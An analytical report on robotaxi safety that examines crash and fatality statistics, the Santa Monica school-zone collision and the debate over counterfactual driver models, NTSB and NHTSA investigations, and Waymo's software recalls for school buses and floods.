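Tesla made the narratives of 17 robotaxi crashes public in May 2026, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, which is missing. If the cars had driven one million miles, the rate would be 17 crashes per million miles. If they had driven five million, it would be 3.4. Neither rate could be compared with Waymo's injury rate or with police data, because Tesla's list includes minor crashes. Either rate would also be uncertain because 17 is a small count, and the expected number of crashes over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from about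 10 to 27.

Tesla's cars have also operated with an employee on board, without one, and sometimes with a remote operator driving. A useful crash rate would separate the miles driven under each arrangement.

Tesla's thousands of crash reports for Level 2 driver assistance can't establish how safe the software is on its own, because a low crash rate could reflect good software, attentive drivers or both.

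Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that robotaxis and human drivers have. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. The same was true of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path. This method works for any company that files reports, but a company with an ordinary mix of crashes could still have far too many. Jang's comparison also ended in 2024, before Tesla opened its robotaxi service.

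### Why deaths need so many miles

About 1.26 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the rate between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Because deaths are rare per mile, a fleet can drive a long way without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

Suppose a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile and it drives *n* miles. Under the Poisson model, the chance of no deaths is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If nobody has died after *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. To bring that bound down to the human rate of 1.26 per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive roughly 240 million miles without a death.

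The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, but the upper bound on the death rate was still 6 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the rate for human drivers.

Waymo's cars have now driven more than 240 million miles. Reyes lists three fatal crashes involving them up to August 2026, and the available accounts do not establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

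- In San Francisco in January 2025, a car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. It was travelling at about 95 mph, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks robot incidents.
- In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo that had slowed to turn, by Waymo's account. A second vehicle then struck the rider.
- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, according to a preliminary police account. Waymo reported that its car had slowed and touched him at about 5 mph.

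Each death raises the distance needed to show, with the same confidence, that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human one.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to bring the upper bound down to 1.26 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 240 million |
| 1 | About 375 million |
| 2 | About 500 million |
| 3 | About 615 million |

Adding two months at Waymo's recent pace to its June total gives roughly 305 million miles by the end of August 2026. Three deaths over that distance is a rate of about 1 per 100 million miles, slightly below the national rate, with an upper bound of about 2.5 per 100 million. Based on deaths alone, Waymo's cars could be safer than the average driver or twice as dangerous. By early December the total was probably around 355 million miles, well short of 615 million.

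This comparison is rough, and parts of it are unfair to Waymo. Waymo's June total covers only five metropolitan areas and leaves out Dallas, where the third death occurred. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, which have different risks from city streets. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for one.

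Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles of driving. Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death, against an expected 58, are much better evidence than its fatality record. They would be a poor guide to deaths only if the software had a rare failure that killed people without causing many serious injuries first. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations suggest that the software could prevent many familiar kinds of fatal crashes, but they can't reveal failures that only an automated car would have.

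### News reports against mandatory records

For most AI systems, the public record of failures comes from the news. We can test how good such a record is for robotaxis because California has also required companies to report collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. The incidents dated from July 2014 to February 2025 and had 565 news reports in total. For the years from 2019, the paper compared the database with the collision reports companies sent to the California DMV.

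The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. Incidents entered the database an average of 170 days after they happened, but shifting one series forwards or backwards by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. The average delay may partly reflect old incidents that contributors added years later.

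The researchers then used a statistical method to find the dates when each series moved to a new level. The DMV's record had five such shifts. Only those of February 2021 and November 2024 also appeared in the database, while those of April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 were missing. Abraham and colleagues thought the missing shifts probably reflected changes to testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise. The Cruise explanation fits poorly, because the DMV suspended the company's permits two months after the August 2023 shift.

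Between December 2020 and November 2024, incidents per month stayed almost flat, while incidents per million miles fell. The researchers attributed the incidents to more driving rather than greater danger. Their explanation is plausible, but the fall in the rate per mile was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), meaning that a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant.

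Abraham and colleagues argued that experts could still get useful information from the news-based record. They read the incidents and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's earliest recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they had already seen the DMV's data and knew the industry's history. In a fairer test, experts would identify the changes before seeing the official record.

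## Cause, fault and avoidability

Waymo's crash rates count crashes regardless of fault, which suits comparisons between fleets but doesn't show what went wrong in any one crash. A robotaxi was involved in a crash if it was one of the vehicles in it, and was a cause if driving differently would have prevented the crash or some of the harm. Legal fault depends on whether the driving broke a legal duty, such as the duty to obey the speed limit or to take reasonable care. "Avoidable" here means that a careful driver in the same place would have prevented the crash.

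These questions are easy to answer for the Phoenix crash of 16 November 2026. A Waymo was waiting at a traffic light when an oncoming SUV hit it and pushed it into a second Waymo. Police suspected speeding but had no estimate of the SUV's speed, according to one of the local television reports in The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. Both robotaxis were involved, but neither seems to have caused the crash or broken any duty. Even a very careful driver can do little about an oncoming car while waiting at a red light.

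In a similar crash in Miami Beach in July 2026, a driver making a U-turn seriously injured a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into the front of a Waymo that had already stopped, according to the company's report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

A crash can have several causes. In the Cruise case, a Nissan driver hit a pedestrian first, and the robotaxi then caused further harm by dragging her.

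### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, turned left into 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the junction. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and quickly crossed the road through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Suburban, a tall SUV, was between her and the approaching Waymo.

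The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She had come from the car's left, so she was nearly clear of its path when it hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary findings, which draw on video from a school security camera and from the car itself.

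The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also reports other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB describes a line of vehicles waiting at a stop sign. The difference could affect how much warning a driver had that a child might appear.

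The published facts don't establish that the Waymo had been speeding moments earlier. Newton argued in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that it probably had been, because 17 mph is above the school zone's limit. But the car had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. If it began to brake about 10 feet before the impact, it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in the preceding 30 feet with a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s². The car's speed records should show whether it had been speeding.

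According to preliminary information from Santa Monica police, the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reported. That doesn't settle legal fault either, because although California requires pedestrians outside a crosswalk to yield to cars, drivers must still take due care. The state's basic speed law also forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even below the posted limit.

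### Waymo's attentive human

Waymo published its defence, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), five days after the collision. The car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph.

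A counterfactual driver model estimates what would have happened if somebody else had been driving. Waymo did not name the one it used, but its established model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe how it works in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. The simulation recreates the road and the other road users, and gives the model driver the robotaxi's position and speed. Analysts mark when the surprising event begins and when it has become clear. A formula fitted to recordings of real drivers then gives the reaction time as *a* + *br*, where *r* is the time between those two moments, so the model reacts sooner when the danger becomes clear sooner.

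The model driver then brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in just over a quarter of a second. It also tries swerving left and swerving right while braking. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that Waymo keeps the best of the three outcomes, although a human would have to choose one action. The model also has a faster reaction time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

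The standard is demanding in these respects. Waymo's researchers acknowledge that no real driver watches the road all the time. Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on 16 conflicts from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The model driver avoided 10 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 12 and reduced the risk by 93%. Sixteen conflicts is a small sample, and Waymo ran the simulations itself.

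The company's post gives no calculation for Santa Monica, but the model's braking figures allow a rough check. If the robotaxi and the human both braked as in the model, the human would hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 by starting to brake only a quarter of a second later, which is a plausible delay. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay by a supporter of automated driving, calls the claim almost certainly true but a poor way to win over the public.

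### Would a careful driver have slowed down?

Waymo's model compares the robotaxi with a human driver who passes the Suburban at the same 17 mph, so it cannot test whether a careful driver would have been driving more slowly. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before any child was visible, because children appear from behind cars at every school drop-off.

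Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo acknowledge that NIEON measures only collision avoidance, which means braking or swerving once in a dangerous situation. They distinguish this from conflict avoidance, which means staying out of such situations. Their examples of conflict avoidance include "managing occlusions", or allowing for what may be hidden from view, which is the skill in dispute here.

Because the model human copies the robotaxi's approach, the benchmark changes when the robotaxi's behaviour does. Kusano and colleagues describe a software release that braked earlier and harder for some crossing pedestrians, where the previous release had passed close by them. Simulated collisions increased, but the change also affected when the model human began to react, and the release still met the benchmark.

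Simple physics shows how much the approach speed could have mattered in Santa Monica. Braking with a given force over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Waymo's braking slowed the car from 17 mph to about 6, which reduced the square by 17² − 6² = 253. The model human's braking, from 17 mph to 14, would have reduced it by 17² − 14² = 93. The table applies these reductions to slower approaches.

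| Approach speed | Impact speed with Waymo's braking | Impact speed with the model human's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph | 13 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 7 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | 3 mph |
| 9 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The calculation assumes that the girl appeared when the car was the same distance away and that braking began at the same point. This probably makes the slower approaches look worse than they would have been, because a slower car covers less ground while its driver reacts, and the girl would have had more time to get across. So with Waymo's quick reactions, the car might have avoided her if it had approached about 1 mph slower. An attentive human would have had to slow down much more, perhaps to around 10 mph.

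Whether to call a crash unavoidable therefore depends on what is held fixed. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts sudden hazards into the path of driving software, counts a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² from the car's actual initial speed could not prevent it. This is a sensible test of reactions, but it takes the initial speed as given. Six days before the Santa Monica collision, a Zoox robotaxi hit a car door a driver had just opened, and Zoox said the contact was unavoidable. Koopman replied that a careful driver might have slowed or moved over on seeing someone in a parked car.

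#### Objections to the stricter standard

Changing Lanes is somewhat sympathetic to Koopman's standard but raises several objections. One is that hindsight would make it impossible to clear a robotaxi, because after any crash a critic can claim that the car should have been going more slowly. The essay finds this objection unconvincing for Santa Monica, where the school, the crossing guard and the children were obvious beforehand. That's a fair answer, but a programmer couldn't tell from those cues whether the right speed was 15 mph or 10.

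Another objection is that a stricter standard could delay robotaxis that are already safer than the average driver, leaving more of the driving to people who may be drunk or distracted. The essay treats this as the hardest objection to dismiss, but points out that the same reasoning would justify deploying any system that beats the average, however it behaves around children. Operators might also avoid busy streets altogether if they had to defend their speed after every incident. Changing Lanes proposes firm rules for places such as school zones, where the need for caution is easy to specify in advance. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what their cars perceived and how they responded, and regulators would commit not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault.

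*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets a "careful" driver as one who is aware of risks in time and a "competent" driver as one who is skilled at driving. It warns that an overly careful model would make robotaxis too timid. In those terms, NIEON tests competence but not care. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) similarly criticizes simulated testing in general for concentrating on avoiding collisions.

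In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that might help, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo says ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids conflict altogether. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver keeps predicting what other road users might do, and makes a new plan once enough surprising evidence has built up. It prefers plans that avoid collisions and keep a safety margin, but also ones that maintain its desired speed.

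Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three situations: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car swerving across and a car failing to give way at a junction. They set its parameters by hand to fit the first two, then tested it on the third without changing them. None involved a pedestrian, let alone a child hidden by an SUV. To settle the argument over Santa Monica, Waymo would need evidence of how fast careful drivers go past a school queue, and would have to let the model choose its own speed from the moment the car turned into 24th Street.

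Outsiders would also need to see the video. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release it, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB has video from the car and is trying to determine the probable cause of the collision, a broader question than whether a human driver would have hit the girl harder. The board does not decide legal liability, and federal law bars people from using its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

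The board invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as parties. In the Santa Monica investigation, the parties are Waymo and the city's police department. In the separate inquiry into Waymos passing school buses in Austin, they are Waymo and the local school district. Parties supply records and technical staff and can propose findings, but they can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and the board writes its own analysis. A company thus has a role in investigating its own crash. This is hard to avoid when only its engineers fully understand the car's records, but it makes independent evidence, such as the school's security video, especially valuable.

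A preliminary report gives the basic facts but no conclusion about the cause. The NTSB published its preliminary findings on the Santa Monica collision 39 days after it happened and warned that they could change. It is easy to read too much into such a report. Newton's article says the board concluded that the robotaxi "did not behave recklessly", but the published findings contain no such judgement.

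Investigators then examine the evidence in more depth, and the board publishes a final report with its findings, the probable cause and any recommendations. It also opens a public docket, a file of the factual material behind the report. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the completed cases and links to each docket. The recommendations are not binding. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department but can refuse to act on them.

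### What NHTSA is looking for

Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the collision and filed the required crash report on 28 January, the last day allowed. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation the same day. It is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also plans to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools, whether it obeys speed limits and what the car did after the impact.

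NHTSA's question is close to Koopman's, but it is about a product. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles running the same generation of Waymo's system, not only the one that hit the girl.

The NTSB can look beyond the vehicle and might decide that the school's drop-off arrangements, the place where the 15 mph zone ended or a child getting out in a line of traffic contributed to the collision. NHTSA's defects office could do little about any of these. The agencies could therefore reach different conclusions without contradicting each other. For example, the NTSB could treat the drop-off arrangements as the main problem while NHTSA found that the software should have slowed the car.

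The NTSB's page still described its findings as preliminary in September 2026. Neither agency appears to have published a final report or a closing decision by early December, more than ten months after the collision.

### Does separating learning from punishment help?

The usual argument for an investigator without the power to punish is that people will tell it more. Cruise showed why candour is a concern when it filed an incomplete first report while its permits were at stake. An investigator that cannot punish can also look for every cause of a crash, without having to identify one party that broke a rule.

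The Cruise case is weak evidence that a separate investigator would have learned more, because the paralegal who wrote Cruise's crash report did not know about the dragging. Cruise also published the detailed Quinn Emanuel report after California had suspended its permits, so the threat of further punishment may have encouraged it to be open.

The separation is also incomplete in Santa Monica, where Waymo is helping the NTSB while NHTSA investigates the same collision and could order a recall. The board's report cannot be used in lawsuits, but that ban does not cover all the factual material its investigators gather, and the docket will be public. Waymo therefore has much the same reasons to be guarded with the NTSB as with NHTSA.

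The NTSB's account is more precise so far. It gives the position of the girl's vehicle in the queue, the distance from the 15 mph zone and the car's speed, none of which are in NHTSA's opening file. But NHTSA wrote that file within five days and the NTSB took more than five weeks, so the extra time could explain the difference. It would be fairer to compare the two agencies' final findings on the same crash, which may eventually be possible for the Santa Monica crash.

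A related advantage, for which there is better evidence, is that the NTSB doesn't license or regulate robotaxis. It can criticise the authorities that do, as it did with Arizona's oversight after the Uber crash in Tempe. An agency would find such criticism harder if its own decisions had helped cause the crash it was investigating.

Thorough investigations are slow. The NTSB took 20 months to determine the probable cause of the Tempe crash. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, so they have driven roughly 170 million miles since the Santa Monica collision without an official finding on how cautiously they should pass a line of cars outside a school. In theory, the harm from a slow inquiry is limited because the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes, and NHTSA can seek a recall without waiting for the NTSB. But NHTSA doesn't appear to have reached a decision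 on the Santa Monica collision either.

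## Defects and recalls when the driver is software

NHTSA can order a recall only if a vehicle fails to meet a federal safety standard or has a defect that affects safety. The standards have little to do with driving skill. So when NHTSA asks whether the robotaxi in Santa Monica was cautious enough near a school, it is in effect asking whether careless driving can be a defect.

### What counts as a defect

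Under federal law, a defect can lie in the "performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. It must also affect safety, meaning it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury when one happens. Driving too fast past a school can be a defect when an ADS does it, because the driving is part of the equipment's performance. If a person drove the same way, the fault would lie with the driver rather than the car.

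A vehicle can be legally defective before anyone is hurt. In 1975 a federal appeals court held, in a case about General Motors truck wheels, that a defect requires a significant number of failures in normal use. Whether the number is significant depends on the failure rate, how comparable parts perform and how much the part matters to safety. For an ADS, the obvious comparison is a human driver, although the court had no reason to consider that.

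In a recall, the manufacturer must give notice of the defect and remedy it at no cost to the owner.

### From a complaint to a recall query

A defect case usually starts with an owner's complaint, a crash report or a news story. If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the company questions. The company faces heavy daily penalties if it fails to answer.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo about school buses, shows how the agency questions the maker of a software driver. For each incident, NHTSA requested video starting at least 30 seconds beforehand, a reconstruction of the software's planned path and its predictions of other road users' movements, and an explanation of the decision. It also requested recordings of any remote assistance and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure that crash reports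 do not contain.

NHTSA can follow a preliminary evaluation with a deeper engineering analysis, then ask for a recall and, after hearing the company's side, order one. Most cases end sooner because the manufacturer decides for itself that it has a safety defect. It must then report the defect within five working days and provide a remedy. Waymo's internal Safety Board decided on the flood recall on Friday 24 April 2026, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) dates the company's report to Friday 1 May. Companies call such recalls voluntary, but only in the sense that NHTSA didn't order them.

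The defect report also describes the remedy. NHTSA may later open a recall query into that remedy, which could lead to a new or wider recall.

### One owner and one driver

Reaching the cars is often the hardest part of an ordinary recall, because the manufacturer has to write to the owners and some never book the repair. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them remotely. In November 2025 it installed the school-bus fix on 3,067 vehicles in 12 days, finishing two weeks before its Safety Board decided on a recall and more than three weeks before it filed the recall report.

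The standard recall form fits this arrangement badly because it has spaces for dealers, letters to owners and reimbursement, none of which apply to Waymo. When NHTSA acknowledged the flood recall, it still reminded Waymo to submit a draft of its letter to owners.

Shared software also makes a single failure more informative. If one Waymo drives past a stopped school bus, any other Waymo with the same software might do so in the same situation, whereas a person who does it reveals little about other drivers. Waymo accordingly estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the school-bus defect.

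However, an update can spread a fault through the fleet as quickly as it can spread a repair. An update introduced the school-bus defect.

### Waymo's eight recalls

TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* covers the June 2026 recall. Waymo issued two more in November, bringing its total to eight.

| Filed | Vehicles | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
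| February 2024 | 444 | Two robotaxis hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix | Software update |
| June 2024 | 672 | Robotaxi hit a utility pole in Phoenix | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Software update |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Robotaxis passed stopped school buses | Software update, complete by 17 November 2025 |
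| May 2026 | 3,791 | Robotaxi drove into flood water in San Antonio | Interim limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development when filed |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | Pause in freeway driving, then a software update on all cars by 29 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes | Interim halt to freeway driving; final remedy in development |
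| November 2026 | 4,488 | Collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic | Software update, complete by 6 November |

The vehicle counts in Waymo's recalls add up to 22,033, about five times the size of its fleet, because Waymo has recalled many of the same cars repeatedly. The counts rise as the fleet grows and don't measure how serious each fault was.

The first three recalls followed collisions with objects. Most of the later ones were about cars that broke a traffic rule or entered a place they should have avoided.

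### The school-bus case

#### A video from Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with no safety operator on board approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. The bus's red lights were flashing, and it had extended its stop arm and its crossing arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Waymo stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

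The local television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo driving around a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October with this one incident on file. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. It estimated the fleet at 2,000 vehicles, about a third fewer than the number Waymo later recalled.

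#### Austin checks its cameras

The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from the cameras on its buses. None of its drivers had reported a Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By October the cameras had recorded 12 violations. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported that the district's lawyer asked Waymo on 29 October to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem.

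Koopman pointed out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the known cases come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, somebody had to see the violation happen. A city with few reported violations may therefore just have fewer cameras.

#### The defect as Waymo described it

Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. The feature was older than the fault, which Waymo traced to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Most of the fleet received this release in mid-September. After the remedy, the cars prioritized staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended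 stop arm over getting out of the way.

This explanation is specific and plausible, but it may not cover all the violations. Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September and linked 12 citations to the defect, the last from 14 November. By 20 November, Austin alone had counted 19 violations since the school year began in August. Some of the 19 may never have led to a citation. Others may have had a different cause, in which case the recall addressed only one of the reasons Waymos were passing school buses.

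#### Violations during and after the update

On 30 October, the day after the district's letter, Waymo decided to release the fix, which it installed between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it assured the district by letter that software updates were in place. In its reply, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD counted five more violations since Waymo's letter. In one, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

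The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Waymo refused.

Those five violations show that Waymo's reassurance came too early, but they don't prove that the fix had failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. A video from 1 December is stronger evidence of failure, because Waymo's own dates indicate that every car had the fix by then. According to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*, the district's police chief said the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a full minute before a Waymo passed it.

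NHTSA had also been pressing Waymo. On 24 November the head of its defects office asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether the company would stop driving in school hours, had a suitable fix and planned a recall. Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after looking at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo called the recall voluntary, but the timing suggests that NHTSA's questions had some influence. The company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025).

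Violations continued after the recall. Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

#### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

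The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

The recall remedy could not have prevented this, because it dealt with software that moved the car to avoid blocking a bus. Here the car had stopped correctly and moved after a human agent gave it the wrong answer. The other drivers may have misled the agent, since cars don't normally keep driving past a bus that is loading, but the NTSB has not drawn that conclusion.

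NHTSA's investigation was already broad enough to cover such a mistake. In its December questions, the agency defined the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that helps operate the ADS. It also asked what criteria remote staff use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. Waymo's defect report, however, covered only the software on the cars.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). It is also examining the other Austin incidents, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route, and intends to recommend ways to prevent more. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

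#### The recall query

NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation on 6 November 2026 and opened a recall query to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo's completion date for the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) noted that NHTSA had marked the total as confidential.

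The finding is hard to interpret without the total and the dates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymos passed 10 buses in the two months before the fix and 15 in the year after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 75%. If all 15 had happened in the first four months, the rate over those months would have been only 25% lower than before the fix. The growth of the fleet complicates the comparison further.

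Austin's public count supports the opposite conclusion from NHTSA's. At least 14 of the 24 violations Austin counted took place before Waymo began installing the fix. NHTSA probably has later incidents, or incidents from other places, that never became public.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, that is decent evidence of progress, because Austin has cameras on its buses and has been willing to issue tickets. But schools were closed for much of the summer, and a city without such cameras could miss violations.

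### The San Antonio flood

In April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo said the defect was that, on faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane they could not cross.

The recall covered software dating back to March 2022, so Waymo's cars may have had this weakness for four years beforehand. Waymo traced the school-bus fault, by contrast, to a single release.

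Waymo had no software fix ready, so in the interim it narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are allowed to drive. Waymo could apply the limits to all 3,791 cars the same day, whereas a carmaker could only advise private owners not to drive in heavy rain, and some would ignore the advice.

The limits are only as good as Waymo's weather data and its knowledge of which roads flood. NHTSA published the recall but told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

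Waymo could have used the same tool in Austin, where the school district had asked it to stop driving for about eight hours on school days. It would have lost much more service time, since schools open far more often than roads flood. Koopman suggested narrower options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route the cars away from school buses. In both cases Waymo chose the restrictions itself. The school district could make requests and NHTSA could make enquiries, but neither could impose limits immediately.

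### Is a recall a good way to fix an AI driver?

Waymo's recalls show how fast and complete a recall can be. No recall that relies on private owners could reach every vehicle in 12 days, let alone in one day. The law also requires a company to act on an unreasonable risk even if no one has been injured. The company must publish its explanation, so outsiders can compare it with other evidence, such as Austin's count of violations.

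A manufacturer does not have to prove that its remedy works. The defect report has no section for test results, and Waymo wrote only that it had validated the school-bus update successfully. NHTSA requires eight quarterly reports and three annual ones after a recall, but these track how many vehicles have received the remedy, which for Waymo is all of them from the start. NHTSA opened its query into the school-bus remedy almost a year after Waymo finished installing it. About three months after Waymo finished updating its cars to recognise construction zones, they began entering closed freeway lanes again.

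The company also writes the description of its own defect, which affects what it has to fix. Waymo described a fault in how its software ranked two priorities, and repaired that fault. A broader description, such as "the car may pass a stopped school bus", would have covered every cause, including the remote agent's wrong answer. That defect would have been much harder to fix, and no company could promise that its cars would never make this mistake. NHTSA can still investigate further, as it is now doing with the recall query, but by then the public has been told that the problem is solved.

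Koopman's criticism is mainly about trust. By his count, two of Waymo's fixes for school buses had failed, and he asked why anyone should believe the company the next time it says a problem is fixed. He also argued that if the fault was new in autumn 2025, Waymo's earlier safe miles provide little evidence about it, because different software drove them. This objection is fair and applies to all of Waymo's safety statistics, though it is less serious if most updates change the driving only slightly.

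Waymo thought its updated software was better than human drivers around school buses, but Koopman roughly calculated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than theirs. That calculation covered the whole period, not only the updated software. Human drivers certainly did badly on East Oltorf Street, but one morning can't settle the question. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports the company's more general defence, that recalls are a standard part of its approach to safety. That defence is reasonable up to a point, since a company that never recalled anything might be ignoring its faults.

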